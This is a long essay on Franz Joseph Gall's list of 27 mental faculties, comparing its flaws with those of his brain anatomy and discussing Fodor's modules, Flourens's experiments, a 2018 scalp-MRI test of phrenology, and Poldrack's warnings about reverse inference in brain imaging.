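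Fodor thinks that the general objection to faculties, that psychologists identify them only by their effects, is a poor one. He knows that Molière mocked the explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing tendency, but he replies that scientists identify unknown causes by their effects all the time. According to functionalism, the view of the mind that he defends, pain is whatever normally causes pain behaviour, and the language faculty is whatever normally enables people to speak.

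Opium is a fairly good example for Fodor's side. Molière's physician explained very little, but he was right that the cause lay in the opium rather than, for example, the time of day when patients took it. A chemist who believed him would know what to analyse. The pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner analysed opium in the early 1800s, while Gall was lecturing on the organs, and isolated morphine.

So a name for a disposition can be a useful first step if researchers then divide what it names into parts. Dietrich cites psychologists' work on memory and attention as good examples. They divided attention into operations such as engaging with an object, disengaging from it and shifting to another. They divided working memory, which holds information for immediate use, into a store for speech sounds, a store for visual and spatial material, a buffer that combines information, and an executive that directs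 the rest. They kept the old words as headings but stopped running experiments on "memory" as a whole.

Creativity is Dietrich's example of the opposite. In the 1950s psychologists began to measure it by divergent thinking, the ability to produce many answers to an open-ended question. Dietrich complains that nobody has since given a coherent account of which mental processes divergent thinking contains. Researchers agree that creativity is many different things, yet they design experiments as though it were one. They also know that people can be creative through the opposite process, convergent thinking, which works towards a single answer.

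Fodor accepts the same condition. He says it would be a bad idea to posit a faculty for every behaviour that looks distinct "and let it go at that", because behaviours that look different may share a cause and a single behaviour may have several. This is largely what Gall did. Young thinks Gall's questions were new and important even though his answers were empty. He notes that later scientists have investigated maternal behaviour, verbal memory, numerical ability and several other items on Gall's list. But he declines to draw up a full table of Gall's successes, because the words have changed meaning so much that the table would be "an elaborate pun".

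The charge is therefore fair against Gall but not against everyone who names a disposition. A name that explains nothing may still refer to something real. The other faults in Gall's list are worse in this respect, because they can leave a name that doesn't refer to any single thing.

### One name for a joint result

A faculty may stand for a result that many operations produce together. James's example is language. To speak, a person needs images of concrete things, ideas of abstract ones, a memory for words, and a link between each word and its idea that works in both directions. The speaker must also be able to turn the image of a word into movements of the mouth and throat, and reading and writing require still more. James concludes that speech draws on nearly all of the mind's elementary powers, so a part of the brain that could produce it alone would have to be an entire brain in miniature.

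Philosophers had recognized this kind of error long before Gall. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Descartes denied that there is a faculty of judgement because he thought that judgements result from the will and the intellect working together. He did not deny that people make judgements. In the same way, people do have a "sense of language", but the term doesn't name one of the components that produce it.

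### Unlike things together and like things apart

In York University's *The 27 faculties of Franz Joseph Gall*, the seventh faculty combines the feeling of property with the instinct to stock up on food. A landowner may own a field he has never visited, and it is his only because other people recognize his claim, while a hamster can fill its cheeks without any idea of a claim. Both end up with more than they need today, but that resemblance is no reason to expect a single mechanism behind the two, though there might be one.

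The list as a whole mixes drives, perceptual abilities and traits of character in the same way. James noticed this too. Fodor suspects that the word "aptitude" misled Gall into treating talents and inclinations as one kind of thing. A person has an aptitude for music only if he is good at it, but an aptitude for murder is an inclination to kill, which someone can have without being good at killing.

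A list of faculties can also separate things that belong together. In Fodor's example, top chess players remember the positions of pieces far better than they remember other things. They do so because they understand how the pieces could have got there, and they lose the advantage when the arrangement makes no sense. An observer who followed Gall's method might still credit them with a special faculty of chess memory. The players don't need a separate store for chess, and some of the memories that Gall assigned to separate organs may not need their own stores either.

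### Verdicts in the list

Theft is a different kind of mistake, because the law determines what counts as theft. If a landowner encloses a forest where a villager gathers firewood every winter, the villager, who may not even have heard about it, becomes a thief without any change in his or her mind. The lawyers who objected to Gall's organ of theft were right on this point. "Murder" has the same problem, because a soldier and an assassin may do the same thing with the same skill and differ only in whether the law permits it.

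The political philosopher William Godwin raised a broader version of this objection in *Thoughts on Man* (1831). He accepted that people are born better suited to some pursuits than to others, but denied that they are born with a propensity towards any particular occupation of civilized society. He thought phrenologists attributed the virtues and vices of their own society, without further thought, to the structure people are born with. He called many of Gall's organs a libel on human nature.

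People probably do keep track of social facts such as who owns what, and some mechanism must let them do it. A faculty for tracking ownership would therefore be a reasonable hypothesis. It would not be a faculty of theft, because an honest person uses the same mechanism to leave other people's coats on the hook that a thief uses to work out which coats are worth taking.

Spurzheim's renaming was meant to correct this fault, which is the easiest to correct because it takes only a neutral word. The other faults remain, and "acquisitiveness" can still be a single name for several unrelated causes.

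### Fodor's defence of Gall

Fodor counts Gall's central idea among the great historical contributions to theoretical psychology, which is surprising given how much is wrong with the list. He admires the direction in which Gall divided the mind.

Fodor calls memory, judgement and attention horizontal faculties, meaning that they work in the same way whatever the subject. If memory is horizontal, a person uses the same memory for a tune, a face and a legal precedent. Plato compared memory to an aviary, and Fodor stresses that all the birds are in one cage. A vertical faculty deals with one subject from start to finish. *Whirring away*, a review of Fodor's book in the London Review of Books, gives tap-dancing and mental arithmetic as examples. Gall's musical faculty is vertical because it has its own memory and judgement.

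Gall held that all the real faculties are vertical. He compared them to the instincts of birds, which sing by one instinct and build nests by another rather than applying a general intelligence to both tasks. Sight and hearing can both be acute without sharing a faculty of acuity, an example Fodor uses to make the point that Spurzheim made with secretion.

Fodor likes this idea much more than Gall's arguments for it. He calls the argument from people's uneven memories a fallacy, because each subject draws on a different mixture of memory and other abilities, as the chess players show.

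Fodor also finds a conflict in Gall's method. Gall looked for faculties in the ways people differ, yet he compared faculties to instincts, which the members of a species share. A gift for baseball may run in families, Fodor says, but that does not make baseball an instinct or give it a special place in the brain. If Gall wanted something like instincts, he should have looked for abilities that nearly everyone has. This seems to be one of the deeper faults in his list. Because he studied misers, brawlers and prodigies, he was bound to end up with a list of character traits, whatever the components of the mind really are.

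Fodor changes much of Gall's conception but keeps four elements, which form the core of what he calls a module. A vertical faculty deals with a particular subject, is innate, has its own machinery in the brain, and doesn't compete with other faculties for shared resources such as attention.

Gall divided the whole mind into vertical faculties, whereas Fodor confines modules mainly to perception and language. These modules supply information to central systems, which do the thinking and form beliefs, and which he expects to work across subjects. He also requires that modules use only a restricted range of information, even when the person knows more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured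 them, which suggests that the visual system cannot use what the person knows.

Fodor's modules are also much narrower in scope than Gall's organs. His candidates include mechanisms for perceiving colour, analysing shapes and judging three-dimensional arrangement. He restricts his book to cognition, which he says is the only kind of psychology he knows anything about, so he leaves out moral character entirely, along with benevolence, pride, firmness and most of the other faculties that made phrenology famous.

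Hufendiek and Wild (2015), in *Faculties and Modularity*, describe modules as the successors of the old faculties and credit Gall with founding the functional decomposition of the mind. This overstates what his list of 27 faculties achieved, since few of them divide anything into operations, but it is fair to his idea that specialized powers might replace the philosophers' general ones. They also describe a later school, associated with the philosopher Peter Carruthers, which holds that the whole mind, including reasoning, consists of modules. Its members have to weaken the definition of a module to make this claim. How much of the mind is made up of vertical faculties therefore remains an open question, and a psychologist could agree with Gall on it while rejecting nearly every faculty he named.

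### Four faculties compared

Of Gall's faculties, verbal memory holds up best. The name carries no moral judgement, and an experimenter can test the faculty by reading out a list of words and asking someone to repeat them. As Gall used it, the name explained nothing, and it probably covered more than one ability, since repeating a telephone number a few seconds after hearing it is not much like reciting a poem learned in childhood. But psychologists have been able to divide verbal memory further. The division of working memory that Dietrich describes supports Gall in giving speech sounds and visual material separate stores, but contradicts him in having a single executive direct both, because Gall allowed no such general power.

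Musical talent results mainly from several abilities working together. Gall came close to saying this. In a passage that Fodor quotes, Gall observes that nobody could be a musician without perceiving the relations between tones, remembering music, and judging melody and harmony. This is a sensible start on a list of components, but he then declares them all to be modes of a single musical power and does not analyze them further. Fodor suggests, not very seriously, that the talent might instead be a good mixture of general abilities with very long fingers. Gall and Fodor could each be partly right, since some components of musical skill might serve only music while others serve many things. Musical talent also involves some social judgement, because listeners decide what counts as playing well, but whether a singer can hold a pitch does not depend on their approval.

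Acquisitiveness is a worse category because it groups acts that have different motives. Spurzheim removed the accusation of theft but kept saving, collecting and stealing under one heading. People do these things out of fear of poverty, pleasure in a complete set, or envy of a neighbour, and the word fits every case because it describes only the result. Yet James himself, in the second volume of the *Principles*, lists acquisitiveness among the human instincts, along with constructiveness, secretiveness and maternal love, all of which have close counterparts on the phrenologists' list. He evidently saw some value in such words as names for what people tend to do. The storing of food by animals may well have its own mechanism, in which case the mistake was to extend its name to human saving and theft.

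Benevolence has all four faults. Saying that a man helps others because he is benevolent only repeats that he is the sort of man who helps. To help, he has to notice that someone is in trouble, care about it, work out what would be useful and put off whatever else he wanted to do. Gall put justice and conscience under the same heading, although they can conflict with pity. The word also expresses approval, so when a landlord forgives a tenant's rent just before an election, people who agree about everything he did may still disagree about whether it was kind. Dividing verbal memory yields smaller kinds of remembering, but several of the abilities that go into benevolence are not kind in themselves. A swindler, for example, also needs to notice who is in trouble and work out what they would most like to hear.

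## Was the list of faculties a worse error than the anatomy?

With an instrument that measured every part of the living brain, Gall would no longer have needed skulls, but he would still have looked for an organ of benevolence. If kindness comes from several abilities that a swindler also needs, there was no such organ to find.

This is the main reason for thinking that the list of faculties was a worse error than the anatomy. The full argument has three premises:

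1. Gall's anatomical work and the general idea of specialized brain regions partly survived the collapse of his theory.
2. A better way of measuring the brain would not have saved organs such as those of benevolence and acquisitiveness.
3. Later researchers managed to assign functions to parts of the cortex, but only after they had replaced Gall's faculties with a vocabulary of sensation, movement and language.

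The list of faculties was the more fundamental error. Someone else could move a real faculty that Gall had put in the wrong place, but correcting the anatomy achieves little if the faculties on the list don't exist.

Young thinks that reading skulls ruined Gall's psychological and physiological work, because Gall and his followers did it more and more uncritically and scientists soon stopped paying attention to his detailed findings. Skull reading may well have done more damage than the list of faculties, even if the list was the deeper error and could not be fixed.

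### Dissections, organs and skulls

"The anatomy" can mean Gall's dissections, his claim that the brain consists of separate organs, or his inference from the skull to the brain.

Gall's dissections were good. Even Flourens, a critic of Gall, credits him with showing that the brain's white matter consists of fibres throughout, and with tracing those fibres from the medulla oblongata up to the hemispheres. Eling and Finger add that he was one of the first anatomists to separate the grey matter from the white. He also made mistakes, such as thinking that grey matter produces the nerve fibres.

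But this work had almost nothing to do with organology. When Gall and Spurzheim submitted a memoir on the brain to the Institute in Paris in 1808, the naturalist Georges Cuvier reported on it. He warned the public that Gall's doctrine of the brain's functions did not depend on whether the anatomical findings were true. Flourens agreed, and wrote that Gall's books contained a general anatomy and a special one that Gall had imagined to suit his faculties. We can therefore infer little about how bad the list was from the survival of the general anatomy.

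The special anatomy was thin. Flourens complained that neither Gall nor any other phrenologist ever defined an organ of the brain. Gall suggests in one place that the organs are bundles of fibres, and in another that each fibre might be a little organ. Flourens pointed out that the brain has fewer bundles than Gall's 27 organs, and far more fibres. He also objected to particular locations. Gall put the love of offspring in the posterior lobes, but according to Flourens most mammals and all birds lack those lobes, and they still look after their young.

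The general idea that different parts of the brain do different things survived, though not without interruption. Flourens held that the hemispheres act as a whole because he could cut a large slice from their front, back, top or side without destroying an animal's intelligence. If he went on cutting, all its mental powers faded together. *Theories of brain localization from Flourens to Lashley* notes that there was already a good deal of evidence against his view when physiologists adopted it. Gall replied, and Young agrees, that if the hemispheres contained separate organs, slicing through them indiscriminately would damage all the organs at once and produce exactly what Flourens saw.

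### The scalp study of 2018

The inference from skull to brain fared worst. Gall admitted that the outer surface of the skull is not always parallel to the inner one, and Flourens was amazed that Gall still wrote the names of 27 faculties on skulls. The most thorough test came two centuries later. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) examined MRI scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a large health study.

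For each person, software traced the outer surface of the head and aligned it with a standard template. The researchers calculated how the scalp curved at 40,962 points and smoothed the results over patches about half as wide as a fingertip. They left out everything below the nose, as phrenologists usually had.

UK Biobank does not measure destructiveness or pride, so the researchers chose stand-ins from its questionnaires and tests. The lifetime number of sexual partners stood for the instinct of reproduction, beef-eating for the disposition to murder, and the number of vehicles in the household for acquisitiveness. For verbal memory they used how many words beginning with "s" a person could produce in a minute. Occupations stood for many of the rest, with lawyers for combativeness, bankers for pride, charity workers for benevolence and scientists for cunning. Parker Jones and colleagues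 admit they made these choices "in a spirit of *mirth*". They found stand-ins for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties but dropped 12 because of low numbers, including the one for benevolence.

After allowing for age, sex and the very large number of comparisons, they found no significant link between any of the remaining eleven measures and the curvature of the scalp. They concluded that an accurate phrenological bust would be blank. They also compared the curvature of the scalp with the amount of folded cortex beneath it. Even where the match was closest, the cortex explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in the scalp, and the closest matches were around the face, an area few phrenologists cared about.

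The comparison of scalp and cortex is good evidence against reading skulls, and it doesn't depend on any view about the mind. Its one weakness, which the researchers mention, is that they measured how much cortex was packed into each region, whereas phrenologists imagined individual folds pressing on the skull.

The study is much less informative about the faculties. The number of cars outside a house depends on income, how many adults live there and whether there is a bus. So this measure could easily have missed acquisitiveness even if it were a real faculty with its own organ, and a match between the number of cars and a bump would not have shown that Gall was right.

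Parker Jones and colleagues expected critics to say they should have used a modern list of mental functions. They reply that Gall's faculties are more like current ones than they look. Neuroscientists have scanned people who were looking at a romantic partner, judging themselves and others, or doing arithmetic, and these tasks resemble amativeness, love of approbation and the sense of number. Parker Jones and colleagues adapted the comparison from Poldrack, who used it to ask whether brain scanners would have shown that Gall's list was wrong. The resemblance counts a little in Gall's favour, but it could equally be a reason to worry about the modern lists.

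### Comparing like with like

The argument from survival is unfair to the list of faculties because it compares the most general claim in Gall's anatomy, that parts of the brain specialize, with the most specific claims in his psychology, the 27 faculties he named. His general psychological claim, that the mind has specialized powers for particular subjects, also survived, for example in Fodor's modules. His specific anatomical claims were the positions of the organs, and he got nearly all of those wrong. Judged by how much of each survived, his map of the organs was at least as bad as his list of faculties.

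John Gordon's 1815 review of Spurzheim's book shows how easily critics could reject too much. Parker Jones and colleagues quote him calling phrenology thorough quackery. He was right to object to feeling heads, but he also dismissed the idea that parts of the brain are specialized, arguing that people had lost pieces of almost every region without any effect on their intellect or inclinations.

The premise about benevolence and acquisitiveness is better supported. Flourens attacked the list without mentioning skulls, objecting that Gall's faculty "is the name of the fact" and does not explain it. The physiologist William Carpenter went further. The entry *Phrenology* in the 1860 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* quotes his view that each faculty is only a way the whole mind can act, just as a steam locomotive uses its whole power to go forwards or backwards.

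Carpenter's objection doesn't help the argument much, because it would count against any list of intellectual faculties, including a good one. According to the entry, the phrenologists thought the mind has parts because genius is usually confined to one subject, some people with severe mental disabilities have one outstanding ability, and some powers seem to be active in dreams while others are not. These are fair reasons for dividing the mind somehow, but they don't support Gall's division over any other.

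So Gall would not have found an organ of benevolence however well he measured. But benevolence and acquisitiveness are two of the worst items on his list, and the first item is one of the best.

### The sexual drive and the cerebellum

Gall assigned the instinct of reproduction to the cerebellum, the only one of his 27 organs that he finally placed outside the cerebral cortex. He was so confident of this assignment that he advised young naturalists to start their research with that organ.

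Eling and Finger review Gall's evidence in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (2019). Stallions and bulls have thicker necks than geldings and oxen, and animals castrated young never develop the thick neck. Gall thought the cerebellum grew at puberty, when sexual desire appears. He also told of a young widow who suffered from convulsions that ended in sexual release. He had often supported the nape of her neck with his palm during the attacks, and had felt great heat and a large rounded swelling there. He judged the size of a living person's cerebellum by measuring the distance between the bony lumps behind the ears.

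Gall was right that bulls have thicker necks than oxen. We now know that testosterone builds up the neck muscles, but Gall considered the muscles and rejected them as the explanation. He insisted that castrated animals had thin necks because the cerebellum had failed to develop.

In the early 1820s Flourens removed the cerebellum from living animals, mostly birds, one layer at a time. As he cut deeper, the animals began to stagger as if drunk and had trouble standing up, but otherwise seemed unaffected. He concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* describes these operations, including one on a young dog, as tests of Gall's hypotheses. Eling and Finger disagree. They say Flourens was following up older work on which parts of the nervous system respond to irritation, and that he seems even to have admired Gall's way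 of thinking when he began. The experiments counted against Gall whatever their purpose, and Flourens's view of the cerebellum has held up.

For Gall's "instinct of reproduction", the anatomy was clearly the worse error. He placed the instinct in the cerebellum, and the evidence against that location did not count against the faculty itself. Animals have a sexual drive, which varies in strength, usually appears at puberty and weakens after castration. Physiologists have since traced much of its control to hormones and to the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Gall's label still explains very little, since courting, arousal and mating may each need a mechanism of their own. But a physiologist who moved it from the cerebellum to the hypothalamus would be making progress, whereas nobody could make progress by moving benevolence to a different part of the brain.

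According to Young, later researchers returned to some of the faculties on Gall's list, including self-defence and the sense of locality, which earlier scientists had ridiculed as fanciful. This shows that Gall raised questions worth asking, but it doesn't vindicate his list, because a topic can attract research without corresponding to any single mechanism, as creativity does. The best candidates for faculties with their own mechanisms are mostly drives and perceptual abilities that people share with other animals, and the case against the list is most convincing for moral character.

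### The vocabulary of the later localizers

The premise about later researchers is correct. Young describes how physiologists abandoned Gall's functions and came to explain the brain in terms of sensation, movement and the associations between them. Hitzig and his colleague Gustav Fritsch had found areas for movement in dogs, and the Scottish neurologist David Ferrier soon added areas for the senses. Some people called this the "new phrenology". Young thinks Gall would have objected, because sensation and movement in general lack the particular role in an animal's life that courage or the love of offspring has.

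Much of the new vocabulary came from cutting nerves. In 1822 the French physiologist François Magendie opened the spines of a litter of six-week-old puppies. Each spinal nerve joins the cord by a front root and a back root. When Magendie cut the back roots on one side, the leg lost all feeling, and he thought it was paralysed until he saw it move. Cutting the front roots left the leg limp but still able to feel. Feeling and movement turned out to depend on separate sets of fibres, and over the following decades physiologists gradually extended this distinction up the nervous system to the cortex. Gall reviewed the evidence, found it hopelessly contradictory and declared such questions beyond present knowledge.

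However, the later researchers changed their methods as well as their list of faculties. They applied electric currents to the brain and studied the effects of brain injuries. Their success could therefore have come from the better methods, but the argument holds only if it came from the better list.

Language is a useful test because the French surgeon Paul Broca used a much better method to locate nearly the same faculty that Gall had failed to locate. Gall had listed a memory for words and a sense of language, and the title of Broca's 1861 report on a patient who had lost his speech still referred to the seat of the "faculty" of articulate language. Broca had examined the man's brain after death instead of feeling his skull. Later phrenologists had placed the organ of language below the eye, but Broca and then the German neurologist Carl Wernicke found language areas in the cortex roughly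 around the ear.

In 1874 Wernicke described patients whose damage lay outside Broca's region and whose language had failed in a different way. He proposed that the two areas contribute differently to speech. The faculty Broca had inherited was good enough to start with, but within thirteen years brain injuries had given researchers a reason to divide it.

### Would the same method have ruined any list?

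Some critics may instead blame Gall's reliance on uncontrolled anecdotes. Even with an excellent list of mental functions, such as detecting movement, recognizing faces and planning speech, he would still have invited people who were remarkable for each and felt their heads for a prominence. Because he could choose one anywhere on the head and had no rule for counting failures, he would have found a prominence for every function.

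This is correct, and it means that organology could have failed even with a good list of faculties. Gall's flawed method of studying skulls was also partly to blame for the list. He had analyzed poetry into several abilities, a better idea about the mind, but gave it up because he thought that poets shared a bump.

But the objection does not make the list harmless. Broca or Ferrier could have used the excellent list unchanged even if Gall had misplaced everything on it, but they could not have used faculties such as pride or firmness in the same way. Gall's map was worthless from the start because his evidence was bad, while his list limited how much of his work a more careful successor could have used.

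### A list that the brain could not correct

In both of these diagnoses, the list and the anatomy are separate mistakes. A third diagnosis concerns the relation between them. In 1825 Gall wrote that he had discovered the functions of the brain independently of its anatomy, and that "brain anatomy has served only to confirm physiological discoveries", where "physiological" refers to the study of functions. He saw it as a merit of his system that nothing in it had ever conflicted with an anatomical fact.

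Flourens writes that Gall often made a similar boast to his friends. If they showed him the fundamental forces of the soul, he said, he would find the organ of each. Thirty-two years after Gall's death, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* still presented it as an advantage that phrenologists had observed the faculties before the organs. It argued that people could therefore use the psychology of phrenology as a philosophy of mind even if the claims about skulls and the brain proved false.

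If the list of faculties must be settled before anyone looks for their organs, no finding about the brain can show that the list is wrong. Gall took this position in his reply to Flourens about the cerebellum. He raised several good objections there. A surgeon cannot be sure of damaging only one part, pigeons are a poor guide to human beings, and an animal without a cerebellum may not live long enough for anyone to find out whether it has lost its sexual drive. But he also maintained that researchers must know the special functions before they can draw any conclusion about where those functions are. When Flourens cut out the cerebellum and found a function, coordination, that was not on Gall's list, Gall called it "much more a singular idea than a true discovery".

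Gall's list was open to revision. He dropped several organs in the lower parts of the brain before he published, and he expected to find more faculties, partly because he could not study the underside of the brain from the skull. Eling and Finger suggest that he may have dropped the vital force because it was too metaphysical, and the other organs because their functions did not belong to the mind. If so, he dropped them for conceptual reasons, not because evidence from the brain had shown that a faculty was missing or mistaken.

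### How brain research changed the idea of attention

Research on attention shows what Gall's method left out. In the 1950s, psychologists such as Donald Broadbent thought of attention as a bottleneck. On this view, people take in a great deal at once, but a later stage of processing can handle only a little, so attention selects what gets through.

The theory explained the results of simple search experiments. People can find a red shape as fast among fifty green ones as among five. When they look for a yellow triangle among shapes of many kinds and colours, each extra shape slows them down. Psychologists concluded that finding a colour needs no attention, but that to find a combination of colour and shape, people must pass items through the bottleneck one at a time. They could then ask where in the brain the bottleneck was, much as Gall had asked where the organ of circumspection was.

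The psychologist Michael Posner studied people with brain injuries and ended up asking a different question. In his experiments, a person looks at the centre of a screen, with a box on either side of that point. One box brightens briefly, and then a target appears in one of the boxes. People respond faster if the target appears in the box that brightened, even though they haven't moved their eyes.

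Patients with damage to one parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain, had trouble shifting attention from the side of the injury to the opposite side, but not the other way round. Posner inferred that this region releases attention from its current place. Damage in the midbrain slowed shifts in both directions, so he attributed the movement itself to the midbrain. He attributed engaging attention at the new place to part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

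The patients could still process every kind of information, including the meanings of words. They should not have been able to do so if they had lost a narrow channel that all this information must pass through. But they were less able to boost the processing of whatever mattered for the task. Posner therefore compared attention to a spotlight, which strengthens activity already under way elsewhere. Researchers could now distinguish the area whose activity increases from the area that causes the increase, a distinction that was not part of the bottleneck theory.

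Posner's own division soon needed revising too. He had proposed that one system at the back of the brain reacts to sudden events such as flashes, and another at the front follows instructions and conducts difficult searches. In 1991 Maurizio Corbetta and colleagues scanned people as they compared two displays of moving shapes, looking either for a change in one named feature, such as colour, or for any change. Looking for one feature mainly increased activity in the visual areas that detect it. Looking for any change also engaged the anterior cingulate, a region at the front that Posner had linked to demanding searches.

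That partly supported Posner, but people were following verbal instructions in both conditions, and only one condition had engaged the frontal region. Behavioural experiments also suggested that even a flash captures attention mostly when it is relevant to what a person is trying to do. In 1995 Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed that many streams of processing compete to control behaviour, and that the current task gives some an advantage.

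In less than forty years, researchers had described "attention" as a bottleneck, a spotlight and a biased competition. Each later theory changed the function they were trying to locate in the brain, rather than just locating the original one more accurately.

### How far the diagnoses hold

The attention research makes the third diagnosis attractive, but the effects of lesions are not enough to establish a list of mental functions, and neither are the shapes of skulls. In 1994 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues built a small artificial neural network that reproduced the effects of parietal damage, although no part of it was dedicated to disengaging attention. Posner's results from patients were therefore consistent with at least two accounts of what the healthy brain does.

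Behavioral experiments, like evidence from the brain, can correct a list of faculties. Gall held that the memories for words and for places are completely separate. He could have asked people to learn a poem and a route at the same time, and checked whether each task made the other harder. If it did, the two memories would probably share some component. Psychologists have revised many theories with experiments like this, which measure only time and errors. Gall's mistake was not testing his list against either kind of evidence.

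With these limits, the third diagnosis best explains why Gall's errors lasted. It doesn't settle which error was worse, because that depends on the faculty. For benevolence, acquisitiveness and most of the moral sentiments, the thesis is right that the list was the deeper failure. For the sexual drive, Gall's main mistake was where he placed it in the brain. For language, his main mistake was how he looked for its location, and a roughly defined faculty was enough for others to make a start.

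Experiments on the brain would not have been enough to correct the list of faculties either. Flourens, a far better experimenter than Gall, removed both hemispheres from a hen and watched it for months. It would not eat unless he fed it, even when he put its beak into grain, and it swallowed sand as readily as food. He concluded that the hen had lost perception, memory, judgement and will. Young points out that nothing in the hen's behaviour justified those four categories. They were powers that philosophers had long attributed to the mind, and Flourens had assumed them before he began the experiment.

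## Why brain scans can appear to confirm a wrong list of faculties

Flourens had to work out what the hen had lost by watching it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have been able to record activity inside a living human brain with functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. In 2010 Russell Poldrack used a thought experiment to argue that functional MRI could have seemed to confirm Gall's faculties just as easily as it could have shown them to be wrong.

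### A scanner in the 1860s

Poldrack imagines that functional MRI had existed in the 1860s. Researchers would have designed tasks to exercise the faculties proposed at the time, and some parts of the brain would have become more active during each task. The researchers would have taken this as proof that the faculties existed and thought they had found where each one was.

A hypothetical experiment shows how this could happen even if nobody is careless. Volunteers in a scanner read about people in distress and decide whether to give each one a coin. For comparison, they read about the weather and decide whether to take an umbrella. The researcher subtracts the activity in the umbrella condition from the activity in the coin condition and calls the remaining activity the organ of benevolence.

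Brain activity would almost certainly differ between the two decisions, because only the one about the beggar involves thinking about what another person feels. The volunteers might also take longer to decide about the coins. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) point out in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* that the functional MRI signal roughly adds up over time, so anything that keeps a region working for longer tends to increase the activity recorded there. Other laboratories using the same stories would get much the same map of these differences. The map would even be accurate, because those parts of the brain really are more active when people think about beggars than about umbrellas.

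The student who believed that calculators contain a money-adder could make the same mistake with a scanner. The calculator's adding circuit would become active whenever the shopkeeper added up prices and go quiet whenever he stopped. The student could repeat this result reliably and take it as evidence of a money-adder, even though the circuit adds numbers of any kind.

Brain scans can produce consistent maps of a faculty that correlates only roughly with the brain's real operations. Suppose the brain has an operation for working out what other people feel. If most of the tasks that researchers call benevolent use it and most of their comparison tasks don't, scans will keep linking benevolence to the place where that operation happens. This consistency shows only that most of the benevolent tasks share something that most of the comparison tasks lack, which need not be benevolence.

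A scanner would have made Gall's mistaken list of faculties harder to doubt. The bumps he found were mostly coincidences, and a careful count could have exposed them. The scanner would have replaced them with findings that other people could repeat.

Poldrack supported the argument with a table of real imaging experiments, which Parker Jones and colleagues later adapted for their scalp study. For amativeness, the table lists an experiment that linked looking at a romantic partner to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. For the love of approbation, it lists one that linked judgements about oneself to the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Mental arithmetic stands in for the sense of number.

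A phrenologist could have cited any of these experiments as the discovery of an organ. But someone looking at a picture of a lover also sees a more familiar face, remembers more about the person, pays closer attention and probably enjoys it more. The basal ganglia contribute to movement and to learning from rewards as well. The result is therefore what one would expect whether or not there were a faculty of love.

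If the phrenologists in the thought experiment had scanned people using all 27 faculties and compared the maps, they would probably have found the same regions active for several faculties, and they might have become suspicious. Poldrack's argument is therefore mainly a warning against studying one faculty at a time. *Peaks2Image*, a recent paper on combining the results of many scanning studies, makes the same point about current research. Researchers who study a task in isolation cannot tell whether the activity they see is specific to the mental function that interests them. Phrenologists agreed about a great deal, and the paper describes brain mapping too as a "consensus-based science", in which a region's role depends largely on what neuroscientists agree about.

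### Selective association

Poldrack wanted researchers to look for selective associations, in which one proposed function engages a region and other functions do not. Selectivity is much harder to establish than activation. Poldrack and Yarkoni imagine a perfectly pure test of working memory that always activates the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. That result would show only that using working memory is enough to activate the region. A researcher who saw the region active in another experiment could not conclude that the person was using working memory, because many other things might activate it too.

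People often infer a mental process from activity in a brain region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote press claims from 2007 about the brains of American voters. In one, the writers cited increased activity in the insula as evidence that people with a low opinion of the politician John Edwards felt disgust when they saw his picture. They described the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, as an area associated with negative emotions.

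Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such an inference is worth. Let F mean that a person is using some faculty, and let A mean that a certain region is active. Then

P(F given A) = P(A given F) × P(F) ÷ P(A)

Suppose one study in ten is about acquisitiveness, and a region is active in 80 per cent of those studies and 60 per cent of all others. Out of 1,000 studies, the region is active in 80 of the 100 about acquisitiveness and in 540 of the other 900, which makes 620 in total. If a researcher sees activity in the region, the probability that the study is about acquisitiveness is therefore 80 in 620, or about 13 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before seeing the scan.

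If the region were active in only 5 per cent of the other studies, the same calculation would give 64 per cent. A researcher who studies only acquisitiveness would report 80 per cent in both cases and could not tell which applied.

Activity in the insula is weak evidence of any one mental process. Poldrack and Yarkoni list studies that found activity in its front part during pain, body awareness, error detection, sustained attention, speech-sound processing, empathy and working memory. Voters whose insula was active when they saw John Edwards may have been disgusted, or they may just have been paying attention.

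To measure selectivity, researchers need to compare a great many studies at once. Yarkoni and colleagues built a database called Neurosynth to do this. Its software extracts the brain coordinates reported in published articles and records which psychological terms the articles use. By 2016 it covered more than 10,000 studies. When Luke Chang and colleagues used it to examine the insula in 2013, they found that nearly every kind of task activated the front part. Activity there best predicted terms for more demanding mental work, such as switching between tasks and holding back a response. They suggested that the region does something basic that all goal-directed thinking needs. Such a region would not be an organ of disgust, but no single study of disgust could have shown this.

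Apparent selectivity can also come from weak evidence. Yarkoni (2010) warns that many scanning studies can detect only a fraction of the regions that a task affects. The map then shows a few isolated spots, so the function appears to have its own place in the brain.

Even a true selective association depends on which alternatives the researcher has tried. Suppose the benevolence task shows photographs of beggars holding out their hands, and none of the tasks for the other 26 faculties shows a hand. A brain region that responds to pictures of hands will then respond to the benevolence task and to none of the others. The researcher could discover the mistake by showing a photograph of a pianist's hands, but would think to do this only if they already suspected that the region responded to hands.

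Selective associations are rare in practice, and a wrong list is only one possible reason. A region may do the same job in every task, but psychologists may have no word for that job and so describe it under many others. The scanner may also be too coarse. It averages over very large numbers of nerve cells, and recordings from individual cells in the amygdala of rodents have separated responses to pleasant and unpleasant things that a scan would merge. Or the function may belong to several regions working together, each of which contributes something different when its partners change. Then even a perfect list of functions would not match regions one to one. So if phrenologists had found no selective region for benevolence, they would have had a reason to doubt the faculty, but they would not have refuted it.

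### How old names get into new data

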